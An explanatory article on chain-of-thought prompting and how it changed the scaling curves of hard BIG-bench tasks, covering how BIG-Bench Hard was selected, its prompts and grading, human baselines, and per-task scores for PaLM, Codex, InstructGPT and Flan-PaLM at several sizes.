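# Chain-of-thought prompting and the BIG-bench tasks that looked flat with scale

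## Few-shot prompts, model size and the BIG-bench tests

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers at Google described it in January 2022, when developers improved language models mainly by making them larger. Larger models did better on most tests, but scores barely moved on some, particularly those that required several steps of reasoning. Many of these tests belonged to BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. Later in 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues added worked steps to the prompts for 23 hard BIG-bench tasks, without changing the models, and found that large models improved steeply on many of them.

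The result matters for interpreting any test of an AI system, because a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or only that the test did not bring it out.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, the paper that presented DeepMind's model Gopher, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

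P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks one token from the predicted distribution (often the most probable one), appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run, called a pass, sends the input through the network's layers once, in a fixed order, and produces one token, so an answer of ten tokens takes ten passes. The designers fix the number of layers in advance. The smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 12 layers and the largest has 96.

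Model size means the number of parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOPs. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. For the largest version of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, that gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the same figure, which is roughly eight times that for GPT-3. Size and compute usually rise together, but not always. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier model Gopher, but took about as much compute to train because DeepMind used four times as much text.

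### Few-shot prompts, with and without steps

Before GPT-3, the usual way to adapt a language model to a task was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on thousands of solved examples and changes its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) popularized a method that needs no further training. The input contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. This takes only forward passes, so the weights don't change. Any gain from a better prompt therefore comes from the existing weights and the information in the prompt.

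Each example in a few-shot prompt is called an exemplar. In answer-only prompting, an exemplar consists of a question and its answer, and CoT prompting adds the steps between them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a problem about tennis balls, slightly shortened here.

| | Answer-only prompting | CoT prompting |
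|---|---|---|
| Exemplar: question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Exemplar: answer | 11 | Roger had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. How many has it now? | The same |
| Model's output | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. (right) |

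The model tends to continue the pattern in the prompt. If the exemplar gives only an answer, the model tends to do the same, so it must do any subtraction and addition before it writes the first digit. When the exemplar includes steps, the model writes the intermediate result 3 as part of the text and can add 6 to it in a later pass. Earlier researchers had trained or fine-tuned models to write such steps, but chain-of-thought prompting needed only a handful of exemplars.

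### BIG-bench and its answer-only format

BIG-bench, short for "Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark", is named after Alan Turing's imitation game. It had 204 tasks at its release in June 2022, according to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022). The review criteria called for novel tasks that current models could not fully solve. The topics range from linguistics, mathematics and physics to childhood development, social bias and software, according to *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of some 56,000 BIG-bench results.

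The organizers ran the tasks on models with anywhere from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. They also gave them to human raters, who could search the internet as they worked. On multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports, the best model scored about 76%, the average human 61% and the best human 100%, where guessing would give 25%. No model beat the best human on any task. (The tests belong to their time. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) is a later set of 23 tasks, made difficult enough to keep two newer reference models below 70%.)

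A typical BIG-bench task is a file of inputs paired with target answers; other tasks are small Python programs that query the model. In TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets, a BIG-bench record has fields for the input, the accepted answers and the answer choices, but none for reasoning steps, so a prompt built from such records is answer-only. Ye and colleagues collected results from prompts with zero to five exemplars.

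The procedure that Rae and colleagues used for Gopher shows what this meant in practice. One task asks whether a sentence states a causal relation, a correlation or neither. The prompt gives five labelled sentences, among them "Drinking this tea calms my nerves" (causal), then a sixth without a label. The model does not write a reply at all. Instead, a program computes a score for each permitted answer *c* by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

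score(*c*) = Σⱼ log P(*c*ⱼ | prompt, *c*₁, …, *c*ⱼ₋₁)

The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. When asked which organ is more involved in sleep, Gopher gave "brain" a log-probability of −0.75 and "all of them" −1.26, or about 47% and 28%, so its choice was "brain". This method makes grading simple because no reply can be badly formatted, but the model can't write out its working, however many steps the question needs.

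### How to read a scaling curve

A scaling curve plots test scores against model size or training compute, usually on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where equal steps to the right multiply the size or compute by the same factor. Comparisons are cleanest within one family of models. The six Gopher models, which range from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, were all trained on the same dataset for the same number of tokens, so differences in their scores come largely from scale.

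As models get larger, some score curves climb steadily, some are flat, staying at about the same score across all the sizes tested, and others are flat for a long stretch and then jump. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes a jump on multi-digit addition. GPT-3 models scored close to random from 100 million parameters up to 13 billion, where performance rose sharply. If only the smaller models had been tested, the curve would have looked flat.

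On a plot of score against model size, the height of the line matters as much as its slope, and it should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing. With *k* answer choices, chance is 1/*k*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists the number of choices for tasks in the hard subset of BIG-bench. Evaluating Boolean expressions has 2 choices, date understanding 6, and naming a geometric shape 11, so chance is 50%, 17% and 9% respectively. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing on Boolean expressions but well above chance on geometric shapes. To account for this, Rae and colleagues also reported scores with the chance level subtracted, question by question. The adjustment left the broad pattern unchanged, though it slightly raised the correlation between a task's score and model size, from 0.33 to 0.38.

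Sampling noise also makes it harder to tell a model's score from guessing. With 250 questions and two choices each, a pure guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 250), or about 3 percentage points, so any score from 44% to 56% is compatible with guessing and counts as "at chance".

When a model writes its own answer, its score can fall below chance. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models that Wei, Wang and colleagues tested scored 0.0% with answer-only prompts on a BIG-bench task that asks whether sentences about sport are plausible, though random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right. Most likely, the models' outputs did not contain a yes or no in the expected form, in which case the scores are weak evidence of how well the models could judge the sentences.

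### What researchers took flat curves to mean

In 2021, it was natural to read a flat curve as a sign that size would not help. Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with its smaller relatives on 152 tasks, 62 of them from BIG-bench. About half of the tasks improved by more than 25% in relative terms, but mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense gained much less. Gopher did worse than smaller models on Temporal Sequences, a BIG-bench task about working out when a person could have done something. Scale also seemed not to help on tasks labelled as requiring a model to break a problem into steps and carry them out in order, although only a handful of the 62 tasks had that label. The researchers concluded that for certain kinds of mathematical or logical reasoning, "it is unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". But all the BIG-bench evidence for this conclusion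 came from answer-only scoring, so it could not show whether the models or the format limited performance.

By 2022, researchers had a more hopeful way to read flat scaling curves. Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance on a task that needs such an ability stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises. A task that still looked flat might therefore improve with larger models. One precedent was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had scored no better than chance on it, and Brown and colleagues had suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the change of architecture that Brown and colleagues had proposed. PaLM also rose above chance on Temporal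 Sequences. Researchers have since disputed whether such jumps reflect a sudden change in the models or the way the models are scored.

Two of the survey's co-authors also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand by the shape of their curves. On 45 of them, no model did better than random, not even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Some of the 45, such as recognizing handwritten digits drawn in text characters, have little to do with reasoning in steps, but others clearly involve it. In "tracking shuffled objects", the model has to work out who holds what after a series of swaps. In "navigate", it has to decide whether a list of moves leads back to the start, and in "web of lies", whether the last person in a chain of people who vouch for or accuse one another is telling the truth. A person would solve any of these by noting each intermediate result. The survey called tasks that models could not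 yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", meaning that larger models might be able to do them.

### The first chain-of-thought results

Wei, Wang and colleagues had meanwhile found that changing the prompt could improve results where increasing model size had not. They tested five sets of models: four instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM in several sizes, Google's UL2, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve. The CoT prompt contained eight exemplars with steps that the researchers had written by hand. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

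| Model | Parameters | Answer-only | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

PaLM's 56.9% beat the previous best of 55%. *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) reports that the earlier result required fine-tuning GPT-3 on a large training set and then ranking its solutions with a specially trained verifier. Wei and Zhou call the curve of answer-only scores "relatively flat". It is not completely flat, since PaLM's answer-only score roughly doubled with each increase in size, but the score started so low that the largest model still failed four problems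 in five.

Small models gained nothing from the steps and often did slightly worse. They wrote fluent chains that did not make sense, some of which never reached an answer that a grader could extract. The paper says CoT prompting starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, and calls the method an emergent ability of scale. Its own results suggest that this threshold is only approximate. PaLM tripled its GSM8K score at 62 billion parameters, and at that size its score on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, rose from 7.3% to 73.7%. On the BIG-bench sports task, even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 55.1% to 75.2%. The paper also tested prompts that replaced the written steps with bare equations or rows of dots, which helps show what the exemplars contribute.

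The researchers' intuition from these results was that chain-of-thought prompting helps most when the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and the answer-only scaling curve is relatively flat. Consistent with this, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on single-step problems with either prompt, so there was little left to gain. A flat curve, usually taken as a reason to expect little from a model, thus became a reason to try another prompt. The researchers wrote that answer-only prompting gives "only" a "lower bound on the capabilities of large language models".

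BIG-bench had 45 tasks with flat curves on which to check this, but the paper used only two BIG-bench tasks, date understanding and the sports questions, and neither was among the 45. CoT prompting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 49.0% to 65.3% on date understanding and from 80.5% to 95.4% on the sports questions.

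## How BIG-Bench Hard was chosen and tested in 2022

In October 2022, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Google and Stanford ran a broader check using BIG-bench tasks on which language models still did worse than people, rather than starting from the 45 tasks with flat curves. They named their selection BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). PaLM 540B had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks, according to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance*. Suzgun and colleagues wanted to know whether the models of the time were unable to do the remaining tasks or failed them only with answer-only prompts.

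### From 209 tasks to 23

*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists five filters that the BIG-Bench Hard team used to choose tasks. An unsigned wiki article, *Big-Bench Hard* on systems-analysis.ru, gives the number of tasks left after each filter and also reports a final round of removals by hand.

| Reason for removal | Tasks removed | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
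| (All tasks considered) | – | 209 |
| More than three subtasks | 22 | 187 |
| Fewer than 103 examples | 57 | 130 |
| No scores from human raters | 45 | 85 |
| Not gradable by multiple choice or exact match | 7 | 78 |
| Best reported model above the average human rater | 42 | 36 |
| Removed by hand | 13 | 23 |

The first four filters are practical. A task needed at least 103 examples, three for the prompt and 100 for the test. Even 100 questions leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. A task also needed human scores to compare the models with, and its answers had to be a chosen option or an exact string, which a program can grade, because an open-ended reply needs a judge. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), which used similar filters to build another subset of BIG-bench, explains that the quality of the tasks varied and that some had only the minimum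 number of examples required for submission. These four filters removed 131 tasks regardless of difficulty, so BBH is not a list of the 23 hardest tasks in BIG-bench.

Only the fifth filter concerns difficulty. It removed every task on which the best model in the BIG-bench results had beaten the average human rater. The shape of the scaling curve played no part. On date understanding, for example, PaLM 540B's answer-only score of 49% was well above chance. The task still qualified for BBH, because human raters averaged 77%, according to the per-task scores in *Self-Discover* (2024), a paper on prompting methods. Navigate, web of lies and tracking shuffled objects had flat curves and also qualified. Recognizing digits drawn in text characters had a flat curve but is not in BBH. An average over all 23 tasks is therefore not a result about flat curves. (The criterion is easy to garble: Wei,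 Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, state it the wrong way round, as tasks on which models did better than the average rater.)

The fifth filter also depended on how earlier researchers had prompted and scored the models. Human raters averaged 71% on the task of judging whether sentences about sports are plausible, and PaLM 540B had already scored 80.5% on it with answer-only prompts in the first chain-of-thought paper. BBH still includes the task, presumably because the filter used only the scores from the BIG-bench study.

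The 13 removals by hand involved more judgment. Schaeffer and colleagues omit this step and describe the five filters as enough to reach 23 tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru, the team dropped tasks that needed highly specialized knowledge, had ambiguous wording or took impractically long to solve, such as tracking the state of a chess game or classifying very long texts. It also dropped tasks that seemed unsuitable for CoT prompting, which probably favored the method in the results. Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks, or 74%. If it had beaten the average rater on none of the 13 removed tasks, the share would have been 17 of 36, or 47%.

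### The tasks

Suzgun and colleagues classed 11 of the tasks as algorithmic, meaning that a fixed procedure solves them once the instructions are clear. These include evaluating Boolean expressions, closing nested brackets, doing arithmetic with several nested operations, sorting words and working out the order of objects from clues. The other 12 depend more on language or general knowledge. Examples include picking the sarcastic sentence from a pair, finding the error in a translation from German and recommending a film based on others a person liked.

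| Task | Type | Example (simplified) |
|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | Algorithmic | Fay tells the truth. Jerry says Fay tells the truth. Vina says Jerry lies. Does Vina tell the truth? |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Algorithmic | Ann has a red ball, Ben a blue one and Cleo a green one. Ann and Ben swap, then Ben and Cleo swap. Which ball does Ben have? |
| Causal judgement | Language | Frank decides to shoot his neighbor. His hand slips and the shot goes wild, but the bullet bounces off a boulder and hits the neighbor. How would a typical person judge what Frank did? |

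Working through the sentences one at a time solves web of lies and tracking shuffled objects. It shows that Vina is lying, because Jerry told the truth, and that Ben ends up with the green ball. But the correct answer to the story about Frank, a BBH question listed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is whatever most people would say, and no sequence of small steps reliably leads to it.

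The line between language and algorithmic tasks is blurry. A formal fallacies question might describe the users of several brands of shampoo and soap, and the model has to decide whether a conclusion about them follows from the premises. Suzgun and colleagues counted formal fallacies as a language task, but *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (Do, Doddipatla and Knill, 2025) groups it with the algorithmic ones.

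Some papers count 27 tasks instead of 23 because the public release has separate files for the three-, five- and seven-object versions of logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. According to Inspect Evals' *BBH*, the documentation for a ready-made version of the test, causal judgement has 187 questions, the sarcasm task has 178, a task about a table of penguins has 146, and the other 24 files have 250 each. That makes 6,511 questions in all.

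### Prompts, grading and models

Both kinds of prompt contained a description of the task and three exemplars. For CoT prompting, the researchers wrote the steps by hand and began each solution with "Let's think step by step". In one exemplar, the task is to evaluate the Boolean expression *not ((not not True))*. The answer-only version gives just "False". The CoT version states the order of operations, then works out that *not not True* is True and that *not True* is False.

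Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the hand-written steps in the prompts for three tasks, and the original team confirmed them. In a multistep arithmetic exemplar, −41 became −61 partway through, although the final answer was still correct. An exemplar for the navigate task gave a wrong coordinate, and one for web of lies misspelled a name.

The models generated their replies by always choosing the most probable next token. A program then looked for the final answer, usually after the words "the answer is", and compared it with the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt listed all the options. BIG-bench evaluations commonly computed a probability for each option separately instead, so even the answer-only scores are not directly comparable with the earlier BIG-bench scores.

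The team tested models of several sizes from three families: PaLM, Codex and InstructGPT (OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3). The main results come from the largest model in each family.

### Headline results

Synced reports that with chain-of-thought prompts, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17. The answer-only counts and the averages in the next table come from systems-analysis.ru. Each average covers all 23 tasks, with the three versions of a split task merged into one score.

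| | Answer-only average (%) | CoT average (%) | Tasks above average rater, answer-only | Tasks above average rater, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 52.3 | 65.2 | 6 | 10 |
| InstructGPT | 51.8 | 68.4 | 4 | 15 |
| Codex | 56.6 | 73.9 | 5 | 17 |
| Average human rater | 67.7 | – | – | – |

With answer-only prompts, models beat the average rater on four to six tasks, even though the fifth filter had removed every task on which an earlier model did so. The results could differ because Suzgun and colleagues used new prompts and another grading method, and included models that were not in the BIG-bench results. Adding written steps raised the number of tasks on which a model beat the average rater by 4 for PaLM, 11 for InstructGPT and 12 for Codex. More than half of PaLM's 10 successes therefore did not require written steps.

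Most of the improvement came from the algorithmic tasks, where Codex's average rose from 45.9% to 74.4%. Its average on the language tasks rose only from 66.4% to 73.5%. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the original data and also found that large gains on algorithmic tasks explain Codex's high average, and that some language tasks got worse. Splitting the results by model size as well shows which flat curves began to rise.

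Later papers often reprint slightly different averages. Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, give CoT scores of 62.0% for PaLM, 67.2% for InstructGPT and 73.7% for Codex. They do not state the number of tasks, but it is probably 27. They took some of their figures from the paper on Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, and Wei, Hou and colleagues report that its authors counted each version of a split task separately. If *A* is the average over 23 tasks, and *L* and *T* are the merged scores on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, then

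27-task average = (23*A* + 2*L* + 2*T*) / 27

The two split tasks count three times each in the 27-task average, so a model that does worse on them than on the other tasks has a lower 27-task average than 23-task average. PaLM's 23-task average of 65.2% and 27-task average of 62.0% are consistent if it averaged about 44% on those two tasks. Comparing one model's 23-task average with another's 27-task average can therefore be off by about 3 points, even if both scores are right.

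### What the average human rater establishes

The human scores gave the researchers a reference point that other people had set before the chain-of-thought experiments. They also show that most of the questions are answerable. In the scores reprinted in *Self-Discover*, the best rater got 100% on 18 of the 23 tasks, so a model's low score on those tasks is unlikely to result from broken questions.

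The average rater's score is a much weaker standard, and it varies widely between tasks. Raters averaged 91% on temporal sequences and formal fallacies, 54% on geometric shapes, 37% on finding translation errors and 10% on multistep arithmetic. The best rater got 25% of the arithmetic right. Adults can work through nested sums given enough time and paper, so these scores probably reflect the raters' effort. CoT prompting raised Codex's score on this task by 46 points, which alone is enough to beat the best rater's low score.

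An average can also combine very different scores. Raters averaged 81% on web of lies, where guessing gives 50%. They may all have made occasional mistakes, but the average would be the same if 62% of them answered everything correctly and the rest guessed (0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.81). In that case, a model that scored 81% would not match any individual rater.

The human scores are also uncertain because raters worked for limited periods and answered only a sample of the questions. Some instructions were hard to follow, and the content and format of some tasks changed during testing. According to systems-analysis.ru, Suzgun and colleagues warned against treating a score above the average rater's as proof of general language understanding or human-level reasoning.

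Counting the tasks on which a model beats the average rater makes the comparison even cruder, since a lead of 1 point counts as much as a lead of 40. Sampling noise on 250 questions could also explain a few of the 10, 15 or 17 successes. The change in a model's own score is better evidence about prompting, because it doesn't depend on the human raters and gains of 13 to 17 points averaged over 23 tasks are too large to be sampling noise.

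### Weaknesses of the test set

Eight of the 23 BBH tasks have only two possible answers, and random guessing would score about 26% on average across the benchmark, roughly half of PaLM's answer-only score of 52.3%. The chance level also differs between versions of the same task. In tracking shuffled objects, it is 33% with three objects, 20% with five and 14% with seven, which averages to 23% for the merged score. In multistep arithmetic and word sorting, the model has to produce the answer itself, so it can hardly guess.

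The questions are also short. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a later paper, put the average input at about 700 characters, little more than a paragraph, and noted that many questions take only a few reasoning steps. Success on BBH is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems that need dozens of steps, where one early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

Some questions can be answered with shortcuts. In the geometric shapes task, the model is given a list of drawing commands in SVG, a text format for graphics, and has to name the figure they produce. The intended solution is to work out where each line goes, but a model can often name the shape by counting the lines or by recognizing a pattern of commands it has learned to link with that shape. For example, three straight lines that end where they began make a triangle. A higher score on this task therefore does not show that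 the model has traced the drawing.

Grading by final answer has a similar limitation. A model gets full credit for a correct answer after faulty steps, and none for sound steps followed by an answer in the wrong format. This affects the comparison between prompts, because exemplars show the model how to phrase its answer as well as how to reach it. Schaeffer and colleagues partly checked this in their own run of BBH. They found that Codex produced an answer on almost all tasks under either kind of prompt, so missing answers explain little of its gain.

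## Which tasks improved with model size once steps were written out

Identifying which flat curves began to rise requires each task's score at several model sizes with both kinds of prompt. Wei, Hou and colleagues published these scores for Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They used the original BBH prompts, and their averages cover 27 scores because the parts of split tasks are counted separately.

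Flan-PaLM is an imperfect stand-in for PaLM. Google tuned it on about 1,800 tasks, using data that included worked steps, so it had learned to write steps before it was given a CoT prompt. The tuning probably raised its scores a little. Fu and colleagues give the original PaLM's CoT average as 42.3% at the middle size and 62.0% at the largest, compared with 44.9% and 65.8% for Flan-PaLM. But both models improved by about 20 points between those sizes, so the tuning doesn't explain the effect of size.

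### Scores by task and model size

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on eight tasks, along with the average over all 27 scores.

| Task | Chance | Answer-only, 8B | Answer-only, 62B | Answer-only, 540B | CoT, 8B | CoT, 62B | CoT, 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 50 | 51.6 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 49.6 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects (three) | 33 | 33.2 | 22.4 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 64.0 |
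| Multistep arithmetic | about 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 32.8 |
| Navigate | 50 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 67.2 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 78.0 |
| Temporal sequences | 25 | 14.4 | 31.6 | 76.4 | 25.6 | 39.6 | 89.2 |
| Word sorting | about 0 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 32.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 34.8 |
| Ruin names | 25 | 42.4 | 64.0 | 80.8 | 28.0 | 48.4 | 63.2 |
| Translation errors | 17 | 27.2 | 44.4 | 54.4 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 48.4 |
| Average of 27 scores | – | 36.2 | 47.1 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 65.8 |

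Web of lies shows the clearest change. Without steps, Flan-PaLM stayed close to chance, and even the largest model got only 59.6%. With steps, the smallest model was still at chance, but the middle one reached 89.6% and the largest answered every question correctly. Suzgun and colleagues had already found the same pattern in the original PaLM, which had no instruction tuning. It scored about 50% at every size with answer-only prompts, but with steps its score rose from about 45% to about 100% as model size increased.

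Tracking three shuffled objects and multistep arithmetic also had flat answer-only curves, but with steps, only the largest model did clearly better than guessing. On shuffled objects, steps raised the middle model's score by 10 points, from below the guessing rate up to it. On multistep arithmetic, the two smaller models scored 2% or less with either prompt, so testing only those models could have suggested that steps were useless for the task. The shuffling tasks with five and seven objects, which also have more swaps, were harder. With steps, the largest model scored 46.8% on five objects and 36.0% on seven, compared with 25.2% and 23.6% when it gave only answers.

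On temporal sequences, the score rose with model size under either prompt. Writing out steps added between 8 and 13 points at each size, while going from the smallest model to the largest added more than 60. Writing out steps made almost no difference to scores on word sorting, in which the model alphabetizes a list of words.

Writing out steps lowered scores on two of the tasks in the table, even at the largest model size. In ruin names, the model has to pick the funniest small change to the name of a film or musical artist, and steps lowered the score by 14 to 18 points at every size. The score with steps still rose with size, but from a lower starting point. On translation errors, the two larger models each scored 6 points lower with steps.

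How does this bear on the flat curves? Of the 45 tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had listed as flat, six are in BBH: web of lies, tracking shuffled objects, multistep arithmetic, navigate, translation errors and formal fallacies. Steps raised the largest Flan-PaLM's scores on web of lies, shuffled objects, multistep arithmetic and navigate. They lowered its score on translation errors and also on formal fallacies, which fell from 60.4% to 55.2% in a second run of the same models that *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports. (Few of the largest model's scores differed by more than 2 points between the two runs, so gaps of that size mean little.)

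On the translation errors task, Flan-PaLM's answer-only score doubled from 27.2% to 54.4% as the model grew, so performance improved with size even without written steps. The earlier models had done no better than guessing. Instruction tuning and the BBH prompts, which list the answer options, are both likely reasons for the difference.

### Losses in the smaller models

Writing out steps lowered the smallest model's average score by almost 6 points and raised the largest model's by 8. With steps, 19 of the smallest model's 27 scores fell and six rose, while 19 of the largest model's rose and eight fell. The 62-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points on average, or nearly 4 excluding web of lies, where it gained 41.

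Some of the smallest model's losses seem to come more from missing answers than from bad reasoning. With steps written out, it scored 0.0% on translation errors, where random guessing would get about 17%. On hyperbaton, where the model picks which of two phrases has its adjectives in the right order, it fell from 62.4% to 32.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Many of its chains probably never reached an answer that the grading program could find, as had happened with small models in the first chain-of-thought experiments. These two tasks account for more than a third of the fall in its average.

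But missing answers can't explain all of the decline. On movie recommendation, the score dropped from 74.4% to 46.8%, which is still far above guessing, so the model must have given many gradable answers. Many of these were worse than the ones it gave without writing out steps. The same small model did improve on date understanding, from 10.4% to 34.0%.

### Two models with 62 billion parameters

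Wei, Hou and colleagues tested a second model with 62 billion parameters, for which Google had continued pretraining to 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the standard version. This raised the pretraining compute from about 2.9 × 10²³ to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The higher figure is about a fifth of the compute used for the largest PaLM.

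| Task | Answer-only, standard | Answer-only, continued | CoT, standard | CoT, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal sequences | 31.6 | 33.6 | 39.6 | 67.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| Navigate | 61.6 | 62.4 | 44.4 | 69.6 |
| Ruin names | 64.0 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 74.0 |
| Disambiguation | 69.2 | 68.4 | 26.4 | 68.8 |
| Average of 27 scores | 47.1 | 50.5 | 44.9 | 54.4 |

The standard model lost 2 points on average when it wrote steps, and the continued one gained 4, so parameter count can't be the only thing that determines whether steps help. On the five tasks in the table, the two models' answer-only scores differ by at most 2 points, so an answer-only test would have made them look equally good, but their CoT scores differ by 16 to 42 points.

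It is less clear what the extra training changed. In the disambiguation task, the model must decide which person a pronoun refers to, or whether the sentence leaves this open, and guessing among the three options gives 33%. The standard model scored below that with written steps, at 26.4%, which suggests it often failed to produce a usable answer. Part of the continued model's advantage may therefore be that it finished its chains properly. That doesn't explain its advantage in multistep arithmetic, where a correct final number is hard to reach by luck. Google also gave the continued model 60,000 steps of instruction tuning instead of 40,000, so the difference could come from the extra pretraining or from the extra tuning, which included worked solutions.

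Writing out steps often lowered scores on Ruin names, but not in every model. The 540-billion-parameter model lost 18 points, while the continued model gained almost 10.

Other comparisons from the period also show that model size only roughly predicts performance. Wei, Tay and colleagues note that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM rose above chance on many BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. PaLM was also trained with less compute than either. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that a small amount of further training, with no written steps in the prompts, raised the largest PaLM's score from 55.3% to 67.0% on navigate and from 69.1% to 86.1% on the sarcasm task. The researchers had chosen tasks on which PaLM's performance was flat up to 62 billion parameters or on which even the largest model was near chance.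 Across all 21 tasks, however, the average rose only from 64.3% to 67.7%.

### Why calculation and tracking gained most

Web of lies, shuffled objects and multistep arithmetic all require the model to work something out and then use the result in the next step. The largest Flan-PaLM also improved from 55.6% to 88.4% on object counting, which requires adding up the items in a list. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern well beyond BBH. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared CoT prompts with direct answers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

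The researchers also ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and got similar results. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from writing out steps came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

BBH gained more from chain-of-thought prompting than any other dataset that Sprague and colleagues had not classed as mathematical, symbolic or logical. They argue that it is not really an exception, because many of its tasks involve calculation or logic without being labelled that way. For example, the model has to count the steps taken in each direction to solve Navigate, which looks like a test of spatial reasoning, and it has to use deduction to answer the questions about times of day in Temporal Sequences.

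To find out why steps help on such problems, the researchers separated planning from execution. On mathematics problems, the model first wrote its plan as a Python program. In one version, the model then gave the answer straight away, in another it worked through the program in writing, and in a third a Python interpreter ran the program. On logic problems, the model wrote formal statements instead, and an automated theorem prover solved them.

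For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately produced only a small part of the gain. Working through the plan step by step did much better, especially on mathematics, and using an interpreter or theorem prover usually did best. This suggests that the models could often plan a solution but could not carry it out reliably without writing down the intermediate results.

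The BBH tasks mostly fit this explanation. In web of lies and shuffled objects, the plan is obvious, but each step depends on the result of the previous one, so one error can make all the later steps wrong. Jokes and causal judgement involve no such sequence. The causal judgement score hardly changed, moving from 64.2% to 65.8% in the second run of the largest Flan-PaLM.

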